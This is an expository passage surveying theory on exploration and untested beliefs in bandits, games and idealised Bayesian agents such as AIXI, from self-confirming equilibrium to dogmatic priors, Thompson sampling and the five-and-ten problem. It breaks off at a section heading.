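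The formal version replaces the digits with an endless sequence of unknown whole numbers. In one case, guessing k numbers correctly earns 2^k, and each guess at the next number has a one in four chance of being right. A student who knows three numbers can repeat them and earn 8. Guessing a fourth earns 16 if correct and loses 8 if wrong, so it loses 2 on average. But a correct guess doubles what the student can earn in every later round.

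When payoffs have an upper limit, a student who is right to repeat known numbers today will always be right to repeat them, because repeating them teaches the student nothing, so the decision stays the same. The greedy learner was stuck for the same reason. Arumugam and colleagues prove that when payoffs have no upper limit, an agent that permanently stops exploring isn't optimal, and neither is one that only explores. They conclude that the agent has to choose at random between exploring and repeating, but the two theorems don't require this. An agent that alternated between exploring and repeating on a fixed schedule would also avoid both errors.

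According to a third theorem, for any finite number of rounds, some policy that explores with a constant probability does at least as well as any other. This can be true only if the other policies also keep their probability constant. A new guess in the last round loses on average and can't help later, so a policy that stopped exploring just before the end would do better. For an endless game, Arumugam and colleagues conjecture that the best probability settles at a fixed level. In the doubling-payoff example, the student would keep making new guesses in half of all rounds, however many numbers it already knew.

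## Players in a game: untested beliefs, mixed strategies and worst-case planning

The two-option learner's actions don't change either option's payoff rate. In a game, the result of trying something new depends on another player, who may gain from keeping the learner's beliefs as they are.

Game theorists usually describe settled behaviour as a Nash equilibrium. *Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) defines this as a set of strategies in which each player responds as well as possible to their beliefs about the others, and all those beliefs are correct. A strategy covers every situation that could arise, including those that never do, so players must also be right about how others would respond to moves that nobody makes.

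*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) drops this last requirement. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player still responds as well as possible to their beliefs, but those beliefs have to be right only about what actually happens. They can stay wrong about everything else, because the players never see anything that contradicts them.

### A market that nobody enters

Suppose a firm decides each year whether to enter a market that belongs to an established firm, the incumbent. Staying out pays the entrant 0. Entering pays 1 if the incumbent yields and −1 if it fights, for example by starting a price war. The entrant's belief is a Beta distribution with 6 counts for "fights" and 4 for "yields", as if the entrant had already seen ten entries. It expects entry to pay 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so it stays out.

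In fact, the incumbent would yield. One entry would raise the expected payoff to −0.09, a second would raise it to 0, and a third would raise it to 0.08, with the counts at 6 and 7. The entrant would then prefer to enter, but it never makes the first attempt. An entrant that minimised surprise would also stay out, because it is certain what will happen if it does nothing, while entering has an expected surprise of 0.97 bits.

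This is a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because an entrant with correct beliefs would enter. If the incumbent really would fight, staying out would be a Nash equilibrium, and the incumbent would never have to carry out its threat. Both cases produce the same history, so nobody could tell them apart by watching the market.

In *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (2009), Fudenberg and Levine relate this to the economist Robert Lucas's warning that a statistical pattern may break down once a government bases policy on it. Both problems start with a false belief about something untried. A government that wrongly expects a new policy to work will adopt it and discover the mistake, but one that wrongly expects a good policy to fail may never escape a bad self-confirming equilibrium unless it experiments enough.

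### How much experimentation leads to Nash equilibrium

The entrant stays out because it considers only the coming year. Suppose instead that it plans to enter each year and stop if the incumbent fights, but to keep entering permanently once the incumbent has yielded three times in a row. By the entrant's own estimate, this plan beats staying out if at least 37 years remain.

Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Steady State Learning and Nash Equilibrium*, study a large population of such learners. The learners meet random opponents and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and newcomers replace those who leave. Each player sees the moves in their own games but not how opponents would have responded to different moves. Fudenberg and Levine show that if players stay in the game long enough and are very patient, their behaviour comes close to a Nash equilibrium. Impatient players can keep a wide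 range of false beliefs. Fudenberg and Kreps (1994), in *Learning in extensive-form games*, also study the link between experimentation and Nash equilibrium.

Nash outcomes have proved harder to reach by restricting beliefs alone. In their original paper on self-confirming equilibrium, Fudenberg and Levine claimed that the outcome of such an equilibrium would match a Nash outcome if the players' beliefs met certain conditions, including one called consistency. Kamada (2010) disproved the claim with a counterexample in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*.

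Even patient players don't test everything. In *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2003), Fudenberg and Levine take an example from the Code of Hammurabi, a set of ancient Babylonian laws. One law required anyone accused of a crime to leap into the river. If the accused drowned, the accuser took their house. If the accused survived, the authorities executed the accuser. The law seems to rest on a false belief that the guilty are more likely to drown.

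Fudenberg and Levine ask why anyone would need such an elaborate procedure when people could simply be taught that lightning strikes criminals. They answer that the belief wouldn't last. Patient young people would commit a few crimes to see what happened, and most would discover that committing a crime doesn't make lightning more likely to strike them.

The belief about the river is harder to test because an accuser can act only after a crime. Young criminals soon learn that accusers name the right person and that crime isn't worthwhile, so crimes are rare. An accuser who learned something useful from a false accusation would wait a long time for a chance to use that knowledge.

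This delay can make entering not worthwhile. Suppose the entrant values each year 1% less than the one before. If it can enter every year, the plan above is clearly worthwhile. If it can enter only once every 50 years, it values each chance 61% as much as the one before. Even if a single entry revealed exactly how often the incumbent yields, the expected later benefit would be 0.07, well below the 0.2 the entrant expects to lose by entering.

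Fudenberg and Levine prove that patient learners can keep false beliefs about play at least two steps away from what normally happens. The proof covers a class of games in which nobody moves twice. A false belief about play only one step away, such as the one about lightning, is much less durable. Their game has no stable state without crime if the river is removed and the accuser gains by lying. The entry game has the same structure, so patient entrants would eventually discover that incumbents yield, provided they kept meeting different incumbents.

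### An incumbent that fights every trial

Random opponents matter to this result. Fudenberg and Levine explain in their review that players in a large population rarely meet the same opponent again, so they have little reason to give up a payoff now to influence that opponent's later choices. An incumbent that faces the same entrant every year does have a reason to make that sacrifice.

Suppose the incumbent earns 2 when the entrant stays out, 1 when it yields and 0 when it fights. The entrant follows the epsilon-greedy rule with ε at 0.1, so it enters in 5% of years even though it expects to lose. If the incumbent yields each time, the entrant changes its mind after three entries, which take about 60 years on average. It then enters in 95% of years, and the incumbent earns an average of 1.05 a year. If the incumbent fights every entry, it earns an average of 1.90. A patient incumbent therefore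 fights, although yielding would earn it more in any year the entrant enters.

After ten trials, the entrant has 16 counts for "fights" and 4 for "yields". Random exploration was supposed to test its belief that it would face a fight, but instead raised the probability it assigns to one from 0.6 to 0.8.

That belief is now true of occasional entries, but the entrant hasn't tested how the incumbent would treat a rival that entered every year. Against such a rival, fighting earns the incumbent 0 and yielding earns it 1, so a sensible incumbent would eventually yield. Occasional entries can't reveal this, so to find out, the entrant would have to keep entering, and keep losing, until the incumbent decided that the entrant was there to stay. An incumbent that also cared about deterring other entrants might keep fighting for much longer.

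Economists call this kind of behaviour building a reputation. *CONVERGENCE* (2012), a laboratory study of repeated games, reports that some players became "teachers", who chose their moves to influence their opponent's beliefs and steer play towards an outcome they preferred. A teacher may correct a false belief or, like the incumbent, protect one. The incumbent benefits when the entrant learns nothing new, unlike the Explore policy of Fickinger and colleagues, which benefits when its partner meets something unfamiliar.

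### Choosing at random to be unpredictable

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One player wins a point from the other if the coins match, and loses a point if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players show heads with probability one half, so each move gives the opponent one bit of surprise.

This conflicts with minimising surprise. A player who shows heads 90% of the time is as predictable as the lamp in room A, with an entropy of 0.47 bits, and loses 0.8 points per round on average to an opponent who has noticed. Two agents that cared only about minimising surprise could both show heads forever, because neither would ever be surprised, even though one of them would lose every round.

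An agent can also guard against surprise by preparing for an opponent who picks the most surprising outcome. Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2025), in *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, cite a result by Grünwald and Dawid that maximising entropy and minimising the worst-case expected loss are dual problems in the same game, so solving one solves the other. If a player has to predict the opponent's coin and its loss is its surprise, the safest prediction is 50–50, which gives a surprise of 1 bit whatever the opponent does. This makes the player's predictions cautious but gives it no reason to try new actions.

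Learning the correct frequencies isn't enough for good play either. Under a learning rule called fictitious play, each player counts the opponent's past moves and plays the best response to those frequencies. Fudenberg and Levine describe a game in which two players each choose A or B, and both get 1 if they choose differently and 0 if they choose the same. If both start with a count of 1 for A and about 1.41 for B, they both choose A, then both choose B, and alternate forever. Each correctly learns that the other chooses A half the time, but both get 0 in every round, while tossing coins would earn them 0.5 on average. They have plenty of evidence, but they assume the opponent's moves follow a fixed frequency, so their model can't represent the alternation.

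In stochastic fictitious play, the player chooses its response at random, using a rule such as softmax, instead of always playing the best response. In the long run, it earns on average at least roughly what it could have earned from the best single response to the opponent's overall frequencies. Ordinary fictitious play doesn't guarantee this, as the alternating players show.

However, a player following an equilibrium randomises only among the actions it includes. Suppose one player in matching pennies can also keep the coin covered. The player believes that this loses half a point, but it actually wins half a point. Under that belief, the player's best strategy is still to show heads and tails equally often, so that the opponent can't exploit a predictable choice. After a million rounds, the player has shown each about 500,000 times and has never covered the coin, so the false belief is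 unchanged. Softmax with β at 10 would test the belief, because it also randomly chooses actions outside the equilibrium and would cover the coin about once in 300 rounds.

### Planning for the worst case

A learner can also treat the world itself as an opponent. In an adversarial bandit, the opponent sets the rewards for each round before the learner chooses. It may know the learner's algorithm, but not the result of the learner's next random draw. If the learner uses no randomness and has two options, the opponent can predict each choice, give that option a reward of 0 and give the other a reward of 1. After T rounds the learner's total reward is 0, while choosing one of the options every time would have given at least T/2.

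Exp3, an algorithm that Peter Auer and colleagues designed for this problem, gives each of K options a weight and repeats three steps:

1. It chooses an option uniformly at random with probability γ, and otherwise in proportion to the weights.
2. It estimates the chosen option's payoff as the payoff received divided by the probability of choosing that option. It sets the estimates for all other options to 0.
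3. It multiplies the chosen option's weight by e^(γ × estimate / K).

The division corrects for rare trials. If the learner chooses an option with probability 0.05 and it pays 1, the estimate is 20. This happens in one round in twenty, so the estimate averages 1, as it should. For payoffs between 0 and 1 and a suitable γ, expected regret over T rounds is at most about

2.63 × √(T × K × ln K)

With two options and 10,000 rounds, this is about 310, or 0.03 per round, however the opponent sets the payoffs.

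But this guarantee doesn't help against the patient incumbent. Regret compares the learner with the best single option under the payoffs the opponent actually set. If the incumbent intends to fight in every round, staying out is the best option by that measure, and Exp3 learns to stay out. This measure doesn't account for the possibility that a persistent entrant would have changed the incumbent's behaviour.

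The entrant's behaviour also depends on which worst case it plans for. An entrant that maximises its minimum payoff stays out forever, because the worst result of entering is a fight. An entrant that minimises its worst-case regret also considers the payoff it would lose by staying out if the incumbent would have yielded.

Dylan Foster and colleagues build on this idea with the decision-estimation coefficient. The learner has an estimate M̂ of how the world works and a list 𝓜 of worlds that it considers possible. The coefficient is

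DEC = min over p, max over M in 𝓜, of E[f_M(π_M) − f_M(π) − γ × D²(M(π), M̂(π))]

The learner chooses an action π at random with probabilities p, and E averages over this choice. The average payoff of π in world M is f_M(π), and π_M is the best action in that world, so the difference between the first two terms is regret. D² is the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how differently world M and the estimate would behave after action π. The learner chooses p to minimise the worst-case value, across worlds, of regret minus a credit for evidence against its estimate, and γ sets how much that evidence counts.

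Suppose the entrant estimates that the incumbent fights 60% of the time, and the only alternative it considers is that the incumbent always yields. If the entrant always stays out, it gets no evidence, and its regret is 1 if the incumbent always yields. If it enters with probability p, the quantity in brackets is 0.2p when the estimate is right and (1 − p) − 0.74γp when the incumbent always yields. With γ at 10, the best p is about 0.12, which makes both values about 0.02. The entrant therefore enters in roughly one round in eight.

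Unlike a reward for information gain, this calculation doesn't depend on how likely the entrant considers the second world. The possibility that the incumbent yields only has to be on the list. Foster and colleagues show that total expected regret over T rounds is at most about

T × DEC + γ × total estimation error

using the highest value that the coefficient takes. A larger γ lowers the first term but makes estimation errors more expensive. The basic result assumes that the true world is on the list and doesn't change, so an incumbent that fights only while it hopes to discourage the entrant would need a place on the list as a strategy of its own.

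### Exploring both sides of an unknown game

*Efficient exploration of zero-sum stochastic games* (Martin and Sandholm, 2020) compares ways of exploring games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and the payoffs are unknown at first. A program controls both players for a fixed number of episodes, and its results don't count. It then recommends a strategy for one player. Martin and Sandholm measure how far this strategy falls short of the best possible one when a perfectly informed opponent plays against it.

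The greedy version always explores with the strategies that currently look best for the two players. It did well at first but then got stuck, as the greedy learner with two options often does. Choosing actions uniformly at random avoided this but was slow. Making 10% of the greedy version's episodes random kept it from getting stuck and gave better results than pure random choice.

A version of Thompson sampling and a related method called Bayes-UCB did best. The Thompson sampler draws a complete game from its beliefs, works out that game's equilibrium and plays it. It therefore still tries an action that the most likely game's equilibrium leaves out, if the equilibrium of another plausible game includes it. This would help the player who never covers the coin, as long as that player gives some probability to games in which covering it is worthwhile.

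The ranking was the same in several randomly generated games, including some with ten states, ten actions for one player and two for the other. But the setting favours exploration, because losses while exploring don't count and the program controls both players, so neither has a reason to mislead it. An agent facing the patient incumbent has neither advantage.

### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

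Exploration can also fail because the agent has ruled out the truth. Suppose the entrant is certain that the incumbent fights between 60% and 90% of the time, but the incumbent always yields. Each entry moves the entrant's belief closer to 60%, the lowest rate it considers possible. At 60%, entering still has an expected payoff of −0.2, so the entrant prefers to stay out however many times it has tried entering.

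Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, call this kind of resting point a Berk-Nash equilibrium. The agent's strategy must be optimal given its belief, and its belief must put all its probability on the hypotheses closest to the truth. Closeness is measured by KL divergence, weighted by how often the agent meets each situation and takes each action. These weights depend on the agent's own behaviour, so changing that behaviour can change which false hypothesis fits best.

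In one of their examples, a worker doesn't realise that she is more likely to lose her job when new jobs are hard to find. Because she is often looking for work at bad times, she becomes too pessimistic about her chances and accepts wages she should refuse. In another, an investor doesn't notice that two kinds of economic shock occur together. He invests more when productivity is low, so he underestimates how productive investment is and invests too little.

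Esponda and Pouzo also find that experimentation can have a negative value for such an agent. In a static problem, where actions affect only what the agent learns, extra information never lowers the payoff it expects. When actions also affect its future situation, extra information can lower that payoff. The agent may then prefer an action if it treats its beliefs as fixed, but not if it expects to keep learning. Esponda and Pouzo's equilibrium describes the steady states of impatient agents, but it describes those of patient agents only if they believe they have nothing left to learn.

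A stricter version of the equilibrium includes only beliefs that survive experimentation. It can rule out a belief that persists only because the agent hasn't tested it, but it can't add the truth to the hypotheses the agent considers. The entrant that considers only rates between 60% and 90% would still be in equilibrium under the stricter version.

Experimentation might at least show the agent that its assumption about the other player is wrong. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) gives an agent a statistical test to check, during play, whether the other player's moves fit the behaviour it has assumed. An entrant that settled on 60% would expect an average surprise of 0.97 bits per entry. Against an incumbent that always yields, it would get 1.32 bits every time, and a test could detect the difference. The test works only if the agent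 enters often enough to provide the data.

### Active inference agents in repeated games

*An analytical model of active inference in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Demekas, Heins and Klein, 2023) studies two active inference agents that repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Defecting always gives a higher payoff in a single round, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of that round, even though both agents would be better off cooperating.

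The agents start without knowing how their opponent responds, and learn from each round. If they are identical and always take the action that looks best, they defect at first, because each might gain by being the only defector. As each learns that the other defects too, defection looks steadily worse, until both cooperate in the same round. They switch between defection and cooperation for a while and then cooperate permanently.

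If the agents learn at different speeds, the faster one tries cooperation first. It gets a payoff of 1 and becomes less willing to try again, while the slower one gets 4 and becomes more willing to defect. For many pairs of learning speeds, the two never cooperate in the same round and end up defecting forever. Adding some randomness to the agents' choices let them reach lasting cooperation for a wider range of learning speeds, though cooperation was still most common when the speeds were similar.

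The successful pairs also rely on an untested belief. Identical agents always make the same move, so they observe only mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Each concludes that if it defects after a round of mutual cooperation, the other will defect at the same time. An agent that defected alone would get 4 in that round, but neither ever does. Here the false belief makes both agents better off.

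Demekas and colleagues left information gain out of their agents' scores. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues include it, and give each agent a separate belief about every other player. The reward for curiosity includes the entropy of the other players' predicted moves and the expected changes in the agent's model. The entropy term is open to the noisy TV problem, with an opponent who chooses moves by tossing a fair coin in place of the television.

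In one set of simulations, three agents played 500 rounds of Chicken, a game in which an agent does best by defecting if the others cooperate. They settled into one defecting and two cooperating. The payoffs then changed to those of a Stag Hunt, in which the agents do best if they hunt a stag together but can hunt alone for a smaller, safer reward. When any two hunters were enough to catch the stag, all three agents learned to cooperate in each of 50 runs. When the stag required all three, none of them was cooperating by the end of any run.

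Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call this somewhat paradoxical, but the payoffs largely explain it. A successful hunter gets 4 and an unsuccessful one gets 1. An agent that doesn't join the hunt gets 3 if both others do, and 2 otherwise. If the other two join independently with the same probability, joining has the higher expected payoff when that probability is above 0.19 in the game that needs two hunters, and above 0.71 in the game that needs three.

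Once all three agents hunt alone, their beliefs about one another are correct. An agent that joins the stag hunt as an experiment gets 1 instead of 2 and confirms that the others stay away. If each agent joined at random in 5% of rounds, all three would join in the same round only once in 8,000 rounds on average. Changing the game worked better. Agents that first played the version that needs two hunters learned to expect cooperation and were able to keep cooperating after the stag required all three.

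## Bayesian agents convinced that a new action would be disastrous

An entrant that has ruled out the truth can't learn it, however often it enters the market. AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, avoids this problem by considering every computable world. Each world is a program that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, and each extra bit of a program's length halves its starting weight. AIXI updates these weights by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected future reward, usually counting later rewards for less. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but theorists use it to study what a learner could achieve with unlimited computing power.

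If the world is computable, AIXI gives the truth some probability from the start. Its predictions about the results of its own behaviour become accurate in the long run, but beliefs it never tests can stay wrong forever.

### A prior that prevents change

Which programs are short depends on the programming language. This matters little for pure prediction, where changing the language changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that it matters a great deal for an agent that acts. For any computable habit, they construct a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI keep to it:

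1. Start with an ordinary prior over all computable worlds.
2. Add a world, "hell", that behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent keeps to its habit, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the agent first departs from it.
3. Give hell 1/ε times as much weight as the ordinary prior, where ε is a small number.

The two parts of the prior make identical predictions while the agent follows its habit, so its observations can't change their relative weight. Theorists usually scale the value of a course of action from 0, for no reward ever, to 1, for the highest reward at every step. If ε is 0.1, the agent remains 91% sure that departing from its habit would end all future reward. A departure is then worth at most 0.09, so the agent keeps to its habit as long as it expects the habit to be worth more than 0.1. This belief is dogmatic, meaning that it keeps the agent from ever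 taking the action that would test it.

The agent doesn't need to be that certain to avoid the new action. If its habit is worth v, any probability of disaster above 1 − v is enough to stop it. For a habit worth 0.9, that means any probability above 10%. The more the habit is worth, the more easily the agent locks in.

Leike and Hutter describe an agent that earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can keep it following a policy that gets only every third bit right, although random guessing would get half of them right. They add that AIXI does succeed at this task if it cares only about the next step, because it then doesn't look far enough ahead for the threat of hell to deter it. Looking further ahead gave the lamp agent a reason to explore, but here it discourages exploration.

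*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to sets of worlds that don't include the combined prior. It pairs every world with a twin that behaves the same way until the agent departs from its habit, and gives the twin much more weight than the original world.

Leike and Hutter agree that such a prior is unnatural, and one could object that nobody would choose it. But they know of no satisfactory test for a natural prior. A designer could require a language that translates easily into some standard language, but would then have to justify the choice of standard.

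A less contrived prior can also end exploration. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with one action that always pays 0.5 and another that pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of one half to the second action never paying and spreads the rest over all possible starting steps, giving earlier ones more. It values a reward at each step at 90% of the same reward one step earlier. At the start, it assigns a one in four chance to the second action already paying, so a single trial raises its expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59.

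If a trial at step 100 fails, the agent assigns a probability of 1 in 103 to the action ever producing a reward. Another trial would now be worth less than 0.46, so the agent never tries the action again. If the action starts producing a reward at step 200, the agent will not find out. This happens even though the prior gives no habit special protection.

### Gambling on the new action

Suppose an agent's habit is worth 0.5. A new action is worth 1 with probability 0.4, and otherwise leads to a reward of 0 forever. The new action has an expected value of 0.4, so an agent that maximises expected reward never tries it.

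The agent refuses because the bad outcome would be a trap, a situation it could not leave. If a failed trial lost the agent only one step's reward, it would expect a reward of 0.4 from the trial and 0.7 from each later step. It would then try the action unless it valued a reward at a third or less of the same reward one step earlier.

A Thompson sampler draws a possible world from its beliefs and acts as if that world were real, so it has a 40% chance of trying the new action at the first draw. If it draws the bad world, it follows its habit, learns nothing, and has the same chance at the next draw. The chance that it still hasn't tried the action after ten draws is 0.6%.

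Compared with its habit, the new action gains the agent 0.5 at every later step if it is good and loses it 0.5 at every later step if it is bad. The agent estimates the long-run value of the new action at 0.4, compared with 0.5 for its habit. Taking the new action is unwarranted in the full sense, because even a perfect plan for the unlimited future would exclude it.

### What Thompson sampling guarantees

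Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, proved that this kind of gamble removes the effect of a bad prior. Their agent draws a world, follows the best policy for that world for one "effective horizon", and then draws again. The horizon is long enough to cover nearly all the future reward the agent cares about. If each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the one before, 44 steps carry 99% of the total weight.

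The long commitment is useful because some rewards come only after a particular sequence of actions. Suppose a door opens after ten unusual moves in a row. An epsilon-greedy agent with two actions and ε at 0.1 makes each of those moves 5% of the time, so its chance of making all ten on any given attempt is about one in ten trillion. A Thompson sampler that draws a world with such a door makes all ten moves.

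The theorem applies to any countable list of worlds that includes the true one, with finitely many actions and observations, and rewards between 0 and 1. The worlds may change over time and may be only partly observable. The expected gap between the value of the agent's policy and the best value still available approaches zero over time. The gap shrinks because the true world keeps some probability, so the agent keeps drawing it and testing the policy that suits it. Beliefs eventually concentrate on worlds that the agent's behaviour can't distinguish from the true one, and a policy that is best in one of those worlds is nearly best in the true world.

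Leike and colleagues give no rate at which this happens, and they show that the agent never entirely stops making mistakes. In their example, a path to a larger reward may open at some unknown time. Even if it never opens, the agent has to keep checking, though less and less often, and it loses some reward each time.

The guarantee compares an agent's result only with the best result still available to it. In the worked example, an agent that has tried the bad action gets 0, and so would any other agent in its position, so the gap is zero and the agent counts as optimal. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps, and that an agent that meets the guarantee has to explore every trap in case it contains something valuable.

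Regret does count the loss, because it compares the agent with one that acted well from the start. Leike and colleagues prove that the Thompson sampler's average regret per step approaches zero only under further conditions. The main one is recoverability, which requires that even an agent that has behaved as badly as possible so far can switch to the best policy and recover most of what it would otherwise have had. They also need conditions on how the agent discounts the future. If the discount is a fixed percentage per step, recoverability is a very strong requirement, because the agent has to recover within a fixed time.

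Thompson sampling can be wasteful even without traps. In an example with 101 options, the first gives a reward of 0.99, one of the others gives 1, and the rest give 0. The agent doesn't know which option gives 1. A sensible agent always chooses the first option and loses 0.01 per round relative to the best one. The Thompson sampler always draws a world in which one of the other options is best, so it tries about 50 of them before it finds the right one. Over 100 rounds, it loses about 50 points, compared with 1 for the sensible agent.

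### Several agents with a grain of truth

When several such agents interact, each agent's world includes the others. In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that Bayesian players in an endlessly repeated game come close to a Nash equilibrium if their beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each player gives some probability to the strategies the others actually use.

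It is hard to find a large set of strategies that contains the best response to uncertainty over the set. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, one such set could contain every strategy of the form "cooperate until step t or until the other player defects, then defect". Because the best response is in this set, two Bayesian players can each expect the other's behaviour. If the set also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response falls outside it. A Bayesian planner usually has to be more powerful than anything it considers, so two of them can't easily consider each other.

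*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) solves this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether a program will output 1 with more than a given probability, even if the program uses the same device. A program could use the oracle to find which of its two outputs is more likely and then produce the other. The oracle avoids contradiction by answering at random, so that each output has a probability of one half and neither answer is wrong. With the oracle, a Bayesian planner belongs to the class of programs it considers.

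Agents can hold dogmatic beliefs even when their priors contain a grain of truth. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two Bayesian agents play matching pennies without knowing the rules. The first wins when the coins match, and it always repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails. The second always shows heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second one third, although either could win every round by changing its moves. Neither does, because each has a dogmatic prior under which any change would bring a reward of 0 forever.

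If the second agent knew the rules, it would know that tossing a coin wins half the rounds on average, so it would have no reason to accept winning only a third of them.

Leike and colleagues show that Thompson samplers escape such situations. In any computable game, even one unknown to the agents, the probability that each agent is playing within a small margin of its best response approaches 1. The result holds only in the limit, and only if all the agents sample from the oracle-based class of worlds. No computer can run these agents exactly. A program can approximate them more and more closely, but there is no way to tell how close it is at any point. Even when the result holds, the agents generally don't learn what would happen after moves that nobody makes, so they can keep the kind of untested beliefs found in a self-confirming equilibrium.

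Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, report in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) that the 2016 paper had not fully formulated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own problem, in which players know the game. They prove that Bayesian players of a known repeated game approach a Nash equilibrium without added exploration. For unknown games, the agents still need Thompson sampling.

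### The price of trying everything

Cohen and colleagues argue that an agent that explores enough to become optimal in every computable world will destroy itself by exploring if it can. Their strictest result concerns agents whose gap to the best available value is certain to approach zero in every such world. They prove that such an agent either causes any given event or loses the ability to cause it. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning it no longer has any recognisable opportunity to destroy itself.

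Suppose an agent has jumped off a cliff 50 times and survived. In some computable world that matches everything the agent has seen, the fifty-first jump brings the highest possible reward forever. An agent that never jumped again would not become optimal in that world, so it has to jump again, and the same argument applies after every later jump. If each jump has a 1% chance of being fatal, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 jumps and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

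The proof assumes that the true world never offers close to the highest possible reward forever, because an agent that found such a reward could stop exploring. For agents whose gap approaches zero only on average over time, Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result, in which the opportunity may remain but becomes rare. They include Thompson sampling in this group, although Leike, Lattimore and colleagues had left open whether it belongs there. They also say that Thompson sampling and two agents that explore for information gain end up the same way even without the assumption about the highest reward.

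One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and didn't test it, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal. The lamp agent's untested belief about room B has the same form, and no general rule about exploration can treat the two cases differently unless it accounts for how harmful a mistake would be.

Simple random exploration isn't a safe compromise. Cohen and colleagues point out that an epsilon-greedy agent can miss features of an environment that appear only very rarely, so it isn't optimal in every environment either. If it never stops taking random steps, they can still take it over the cliff.

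### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. At each step, Mentee either takes the action that looks best given its current beliefs or lets the mentor choose. The more information it expects to gain by watching the mentor for a while, the more likely it is to defer. Because its initial uncertainty limits how much it can learn, its probability of deferring falls to zero. In the long run, its value is at least as high as the mentor's. The proof assumes that Mentee's hypotheses include the true world and the mentor's actual policy, and that its planning horizon doesn't grow without limit.

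The test used a grid of 100 squares. Some squares dispensed rewards and others were traps, which gave an agent a reward of −30 at every step after it entered. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor, the Thompson sampler and the two information-seeking agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7% of steps.

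This test favours Mentee, since the mentor knew exactly what Mentee needed to avoid. Cohen and colleagues also warn that Mentee is safe only when it is exploring. At other times, it could still enter a trap because it wrongly believed that doing so was the best action.

A mentor can also pass on untested beliefs. In the worked example, a mentor that never tries the new action teaches Mentee nothing about it, and Mentee keeps to a habit worth 0.5 even if the new action is worth 1. This is consistent with the theorem, because Mentee still does as well as its mentor. Someone who fears traps may accept that, but the remedy is limited by how well the mentor knows which new actions are safe.

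### When an action is evidence about the world

AIXI treats its actions as choices made from outside the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Each of their hypotheses describes a whole "universe" that includes the agent. When such an agent considers an action, it infers what having taken that action would reveal about its universe.

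This can help agents cooperate. An agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma once against an exact copy of itself can reason that if it cooperates, the copy will too. Under standard game theory, the agent should defect, because neither player's choice causes the other's.

But the same reasoning can make a dogmatic belief much harder to notice. Suppose an agent's habit is worth 0.5, and it considers two possible universes. In the good universe, which it gives a probability of 99%, the new action is worth 1, and agents like itself take it once in 100,000 steps. In the bad universe, the new action leads to a reward of 0 forever, and agents like itself take it once in 100 steps. An ordinary Bayesian agent would value the new action at 0.99 and take it at once. The embedded agent reasons that if it took the action, it would probably be in the universe where agents like itself take it more often.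 Bayes' rule then gives the bad universe a probability of 91%, so the embedded agent values the action at only 0.09, less than the 0.5 from its habit.

In this case the agent eventually takes the new action. Each step on which it keeps to its habit is slight evidence that it is in the good universe, and after about 230 such steps the new action looks better. But if the agent would never take the new action in the good universe, taking it would prove that the agent was in the bad one. The agent could then become almost certain that it was in the good universe and still expect disaster if it changed its behaviour.

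*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defines a subjective embedded equilibrium as a state in which each agent responds as well as possible to its own beliefs about the universe, including how its actions relate to those of others. The paper proves that its agents come close to such a state if their hypotheses include the true universe. This protects only weakly against lock-in, because the definition allows almost any behaviour that brings some reward. The agents need only believe that any departure from that behaviour is a sign of a worthless universe. As long as nobody departs, nothing they observe counts against that belief.

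### The five-and-ten problem

Researchers in agent foundations have found a version of this problem in pure logic, with no probabilities and no prior to blame. An agent can take a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note. It knows its own program, which searches for proofs of what it would get for each choice and then takes the better one. It should obviously take the ten, but it may prove the following statement first:

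"If I take the five, I get 5, and if I take the ten, I get 0."

The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose the agent finds a proof of the statement. It then takes the five, because 5 is more than 0.
2. The first half of the statement is now true. The second half is true as well, because in standard logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, and the agent doesn't take the ten.
3. The agent can work through steps 1 and 2 itself, since it knows its own program. It can therefore prove that if the statement is provable, it is true.
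4. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, any system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement.

The agent therefore finds the proof, takes the five and leaves the ten. It has made no logical error, but the statement it proved is true only because the agent acts on it. Similarly, the dogmatic agent never tests its fear of hell because it keeps to its habit.

### The chicken rule

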